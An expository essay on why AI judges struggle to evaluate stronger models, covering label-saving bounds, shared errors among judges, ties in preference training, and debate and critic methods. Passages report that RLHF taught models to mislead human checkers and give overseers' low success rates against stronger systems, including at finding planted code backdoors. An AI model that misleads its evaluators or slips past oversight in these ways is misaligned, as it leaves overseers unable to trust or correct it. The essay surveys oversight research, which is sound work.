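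Relying on the judge alone can reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and grades other models by comparing their answers with its own. Model A gets the same 80 right and 5 more, while model B gets the same 80 right and 10 more. Each extra correct answer contradicts the judge and loses a point. Model A therefore scores 95 and model B scores 90, although B is better, and there is no tie to signal the problem. Dorner and colleagues prove that this reversal always happens with yes-or-no questions if the evaluated models are right wherever the judge is right.

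With real models, the ranking errors were smaller but still serious. Llama 3 70B answers 79% of questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. When Dorner and colleagues used its answers to grade the ten best models, the ranking came out badly scrambled, though not reversed.

The usual remedy is to have experts score a small random sample as well. Suppose the judge passes 84% of 10,000 answers. On another 100 answers that both have scored, the judge passes 86 and the experts pass 90. The evaluator adds the 4-point difference to 84% and estimates that 88% of the model's answers are right. This method is correct on average however biased the judge is, but with only 100 expert labels the correction is uncertain.

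The proof then has three steps:

1. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the experts' scores and the judge's. However many answers the judge scores, $n$ expert labels are worth at most $n/(1-\rho^2)$ labels without a judge. No unbiased method that uses only these scores can do better.

2. Assume that the judge agrees with the experts at least half of the time, but no more often than the evaluated model is right. For yes-or-no questions, this means that the judge is no more accurate than the model.

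3. Under that assumption, $\rho^2$ is at most 0.5. The expert labels are therefore worth at most twice their number, so the judge can save at most half of them.

The judge's mistakes limit the correlation. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right, and the judge disagrees with the experts on 100. At best, the judge flags all 100 wrong answers along with 100 correct ones, so half its flags are wrong. Then $\rho^2$ is 0.44, and 100 expert labels are worth 180. If the judge instead misses 50 wrong answers and flags 50 correct ones, it still agrees with the experts 90% of the time, but 100 labels are worth only about 125.

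High agreement with experts doesn't guarantee that a judge will save any expert labels. A judge that rejected a random tenth of this model's answers would agree with the experts 82% of the time and have no average bias, but it would save no labels.

Dorner and colleagues calculated the largest possible saving in labels on real data. On MMLU, an AI judge saved less than half of the labels unless a leading model graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 judged chat answers by six models, the saving came close to half for some models but never reached it. The MT-Bench test left out every comparison that either the experts or GPT-4 had called a tie. The remaining comparisons were probably easier to judge, so the saving might be smaller on a full set that included near-equal answers.

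A judge's uncertainty contains extra information, but not enough to overcome the limit on evaluating frontier models. When Dorner and colleagues replaced Llama 3.1 405B's right-or-wrong verdicts with the probability it gave to each answer, they needed fewer ground-truth labels. But the judge still cut the number of labels needed by less than half when it graded the stronger Claude 3.5.

### What the theorem leaves open

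The limit is much looser when judging is easier than doing the task. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the evaluated model, one expert label can be worth up to four, and if it makes a tenth as many, up to 20. Evaluators can also choose which answers experts label instead of sampling them uniformly, which may help when the judge is unusually strong in some subjects. But when GPT-4 graded Claude, a label was worth less than two in all 57 MMLU subjects.

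The proof covers only unbiased estimates, so it doesn't apply to the slightly biased method of Shen and colleagues.

The assumption about accuracy also fits right-or-wrong questions better than votes between two systems. If the systems are evenly matched, $b$ is a win rate of about 50%, and any useful judge agrees with the experts more often than that. The twofold limit then doesn't apply, but the formula in the first step still does. For a judge that makes mistakes equally often in both directions, $\rho$ is twice the agreement rate minus 1. At 85% agreement, 100 expert labels are worth about 196, compared with about 111 at 66%, which is roughly the figure for GDPval's automated grader.

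The theorem concerns averages, so a judge that is of little use for measuring a stronger model's accuracy can still be valuable for catching its mistakes. The judge that flagged all 100 wrong answers saved less than half of the labels needed to measure the model's accuracy, but it would be an excellent filter, since it would stop every wrong answer while raising 100 false alarms.

The theorem also assumes the experts' scores are correct. If the work exceeds the experts' ability too, collecting more of their labels won't help.

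### Shared errors and persuasive answers

A judge that doesn't know which answer is right may declare a tie. But if it shares a false belief with one of the systems, it will confidently vote for that system, and if both systems share it, the judge may pick the better-written answer. These last two failures can be worse than indecision, and neither raises the tie rate.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how often models share mistakes. Their similarity measure compares two models' observed agreement with the agreement expected of independent models that are equally accurate:

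$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{expected agreement}}{1 - \text{expected agreement}}.$$

Two independent models that are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions will agree on 82% of them. If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is 0.5. On multiple-choice questions, two wrong answers count as agreement only if the models pick the same option. The full measure also uses the probabilities that the models give to each option.

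Nine models then judged free-text answers by 39 models to difficult questions, without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. But on a multiple-choice version with known answers, Llama was more accurate, by 51% to 41%. Across all the judges, the correlation between the score a judge gave a model and the model's similarity to that judge averaged 0.84. This is partly because more accurate models are also more similar to capable judges. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

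They also compared 130 models from different developers and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. These results are correlations from multiple-choice tests of models released by early 2025, so they don't show that similarity causes the favoritism. But they mean that choosing a judge from another company is not enough to rule out favoritism.

Newer models share many errors too. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs from RewardBench 2. Each model was right on 91% to 93% of the pairs. If their errors were independent, a majority vote would have been right on about 98%, but it was right on only 93.3%. On average, two of the models made the same error 7.7 times as often as two independent judges would.

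The table compares this panel with a mixed one of six leading models and five much weaker ones. PKU-SafeRLHF is a set of preference pairs about safety. The last column gives the estimated number of independent judges that would provide as much statistical information as the panel.

| Panel | Test | Average judge | Majority vote | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, Claude and Grok | RewardBench 2 | 92% | 93.3% | 1.4 |
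| GPT, Claude and Grok | PKU-SafeRLHF | 71% | 68.0% | 1.4 |
| Mixed panel of 11 | RewardBench 2 | 78% | 91.5% | 3.8 |
| Mixed panel of 11 | PKU-SafeRLHF | 67% | 71.3% | 3.1 |

Weaker judges added independent evidence, but on RewardBench 2 this didn't make up for their lower accuracy. On the safety pairs, where the leading models were much less accurate, the mixed panel did better than the three leading models.

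When AI judges agree unanimously, their verdict is less reliable than it may seem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and counted the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The models were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and wrong on 29 of those, though some of the 29 may be ambiguous sentences on which people also disagreed. The whole panel was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for its best model.

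Different kinds of judges can also make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a specialized grading model. Unstated grading conventions and disagreement among the human raters may explain some of these errors.

How much shared errors matter also depends on how often each judge is wrong. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two judges both accept a false claim. If their error rates on false claims are $p_1$ and $p_2$ and the correlation between their errors is $\rho$, the rate is

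$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

Suppose one judge accepts 10% of false claims and the other accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, both accept the same false claim 0.5% of the time, so their disagreements reveal nine-tenths of the false claims the better judge accepts. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3, both accept about 2.5% of false claims, and disagreements reveal only about half of the ones the better judge accepts.

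Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on true and false claims, using both the models' written answers and probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between probe errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both probes accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of probe it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. For catching false claims, a more accurate judge may be a better choice than one from a different family.

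Evaluators can find some shared errors without knowing the correct answers. Gorbett and colleagues ask each judge about a claim and its opposite, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "smaller". A judge that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. This check can't detect a judge that consistently accepts the false claim and rejects the true one.

Persuasive answers can also mislead judges without producing ties. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people a few minutes to check answers from a model before and after it was trained on human approval. The training made the answers more convincing but no more accurate, and people accepted wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming problems. The judges would have given a better warning if they had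 noticed their confusion and declared ties.

### What ties do in preference training

Developers also train models on judges' verdicts. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a common training method, uses pairs of answers with a labeled winner. It makes the winner more likely relative to the loser, compared with the model before training. If $m$ is the size of this shift, multiplied by a constant, DPO minimizes

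$$-\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}.$$

The fraction is the model's implied probability that the labeled winner is better. If judges would split evenly on a pair, $m$ should be zero. But a dataset often has only one verdict per pair, and DPO initially weights that verdict the same whether judges would have split evenly or agreed unanimously.

Forcing judges to choose between near-equal answers is most harmful when the judges share a bias. If they choose at random, the model learns arbitrary preferences, many of which should cancel out. But if they settle close calls by picking the longer answer, their mistakes all favor length, and the model learns to write longer answers.

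Many developers leave close pairs out of their training data. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) notes that Meta discarded pairs of similar answers when it trained Llama 3, and that the developers of Qwen2 used only the best- and worst-scoring answers from each batch. In the paper's own experiments with standard DPO, translations and summaries got worse when near-equal pairs were added with the slightly better answer labeled as the winner.

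They then replaced the Bradley–Terry model inside DPO with the Rao–Kupper and Davidson models, which allow ties. For a tied pair, these versions push $m$ toward zero. Performance no longer suffered, and the trained models stayed closer to their starting point. On new translations, a model trained with standard DPO on clear pairs alone recognized 87% of clear pairs but only 33% of ties. A Rao–Kupper version trained on both kinds recognized 75% of clear pairs and 72% of ties. The standard model usually preferred one of two tied translations with near certainty. So a model trained without ties may look decisive where its training gave it no guidance. The ties here were pairs with almost equal automatic scores, and human judges might not have called them ties.

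*Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) also models ties explicitly, and warns that ignoring them distorts estimates of how strongly people prefer one answer to another. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) handles datasets with no recorded ties. It estimates whether each label is correct, reversed or effectively a tie, then reinforces the pair, reverses it or discourages a strong preference. Across 57 combinations of model, dataset and test, it won 60.5% of comparisons with standard DPO on average, against 55.5% for the next-best method. The evidence for each correction comes from the model being trained, so the method is unlikely to fix an error that the model and the judge share.

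In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that in about half of the pairs in two popular datasets, the two answers' model-assigned scores differed by less than one point. DPO worked less well as the scores got closer, but close pairs still helped when the model was trained to imitate the preferred answer. Imitation requires a good example, but it doesn't require the other answer to be worse. Answers can therefore still be useful for training when few pairs have a clear winner, though imitation gives the model little indication of how to improve on them.

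Ties don't always matter this much. *RENEW* (2026) trains models to predict what will happen in mazes and puzzles, and finds only small, inconsistent differences between dropping ties and labeling them as even. A program with access to the truth records a tie only when two predictions have exactly the same error, so there are no missed differences to recover.

### Debate, critics and tools

A judge that can't assess a whole answer may still be able to check individual points. In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and point out each other's mistakes, so the judge only has to decide which model is right about the points in dispute. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Judges answered questions about stories they could not read, after a debate between two models that could. Human judges were right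 88% of the time and model judges 76%, compared with 60% and 48% without the debate.

Debate helps less when the debaters' advantage over the judge is skill rather than access to a text the judge can't see. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) found that debate helped when the debaters had information the judge lacked, but on other tasks, such as mathematics, it gave mixed results compared with letting the judge answer alone. Debate can also fail when both debaters hold the same misconception, because neither will expose it.

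A critic model has the narrower job of pointing out possible mistakes for the judge to check. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained one to review code. On code with naturally occurring errors, reviewers preferred the model's critiques to those of paid human contractors in 63% of cases. The critic also reported bugs that didn't exist, but people working with it made fewer false reports than the critic did alone and caught about as many real bugs.

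Tools can free a judge from relying on its own knowledge. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveys judges that reach a verdict by running explicit checks, whereas an ordinary model judge works only from the answer and the context it receives. A judge of a financial model could recalculate the totals, and a judge of a legal brief could look up each cited case. Such checks help by making judging easier than doing the task, which is the condition in Dorner and colleagues' result for saving more than half of the expert labels.

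A weak judge can also help train a model stronger than itself. Goel and colleagues trained models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on labels from models of 1 to 3 billion that had already specialized in the task. The larger models' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, above their supervisors' 79.2%. Training on correct labels would have raised it to 86.3%. The gains were larger where the two models made different mistakes, so they may shrink as capable models become more similar.

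None of these methods removes the effect of a large gap in ability. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimated how often an overseer would succeed against a system 400 points stronger on a scale of general ability similar to chess ratings. The estimates were 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia (a game in which players try to identify a hidden enemy) and 10.0% for finding a backdoor planted in code. Success rates were lower still against stronger systems. These are games with clear winners, so the exact rates may not carry over to ordinary work, but the differences between them suggest that the type of task matters as much as the method.

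### Work that a program can check

A judge can sometimes check work far beyond its own ability, as with formal proofs. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results by fixed rules, so the judge doesn't need to understand the proof or be able to find it. Neither persuasive writing nor a misconception shared by the author and every available judge can make an invalid step pass.

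Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what it should. In Lean, subtraction between natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and a statement written without accounting for this may be true for an unintended reason. Proofs about software have the same problem. If the only requirement for a sorting program is that its output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it, so the output must also be required to contain the same items as the input. Reading such a statement carefully is usually much easier than checking a long proof, although it can be hard for a large program with many requirements.

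Ordinary software tests protect less well because they cover only the cases someone thought to include. The coding audits found tests that accepted incomplete fixes and others that rejected working ones.

Much professional work has no such check. A program can confirm that every quotation in a contract summary is accurate, but deciding whether a missing clause matters takes legal judgment and knowledge of the client. A treatment plan or an economic policy has results only after someone acts on it, and even then it may be unclear whether the alternative would have worked better.
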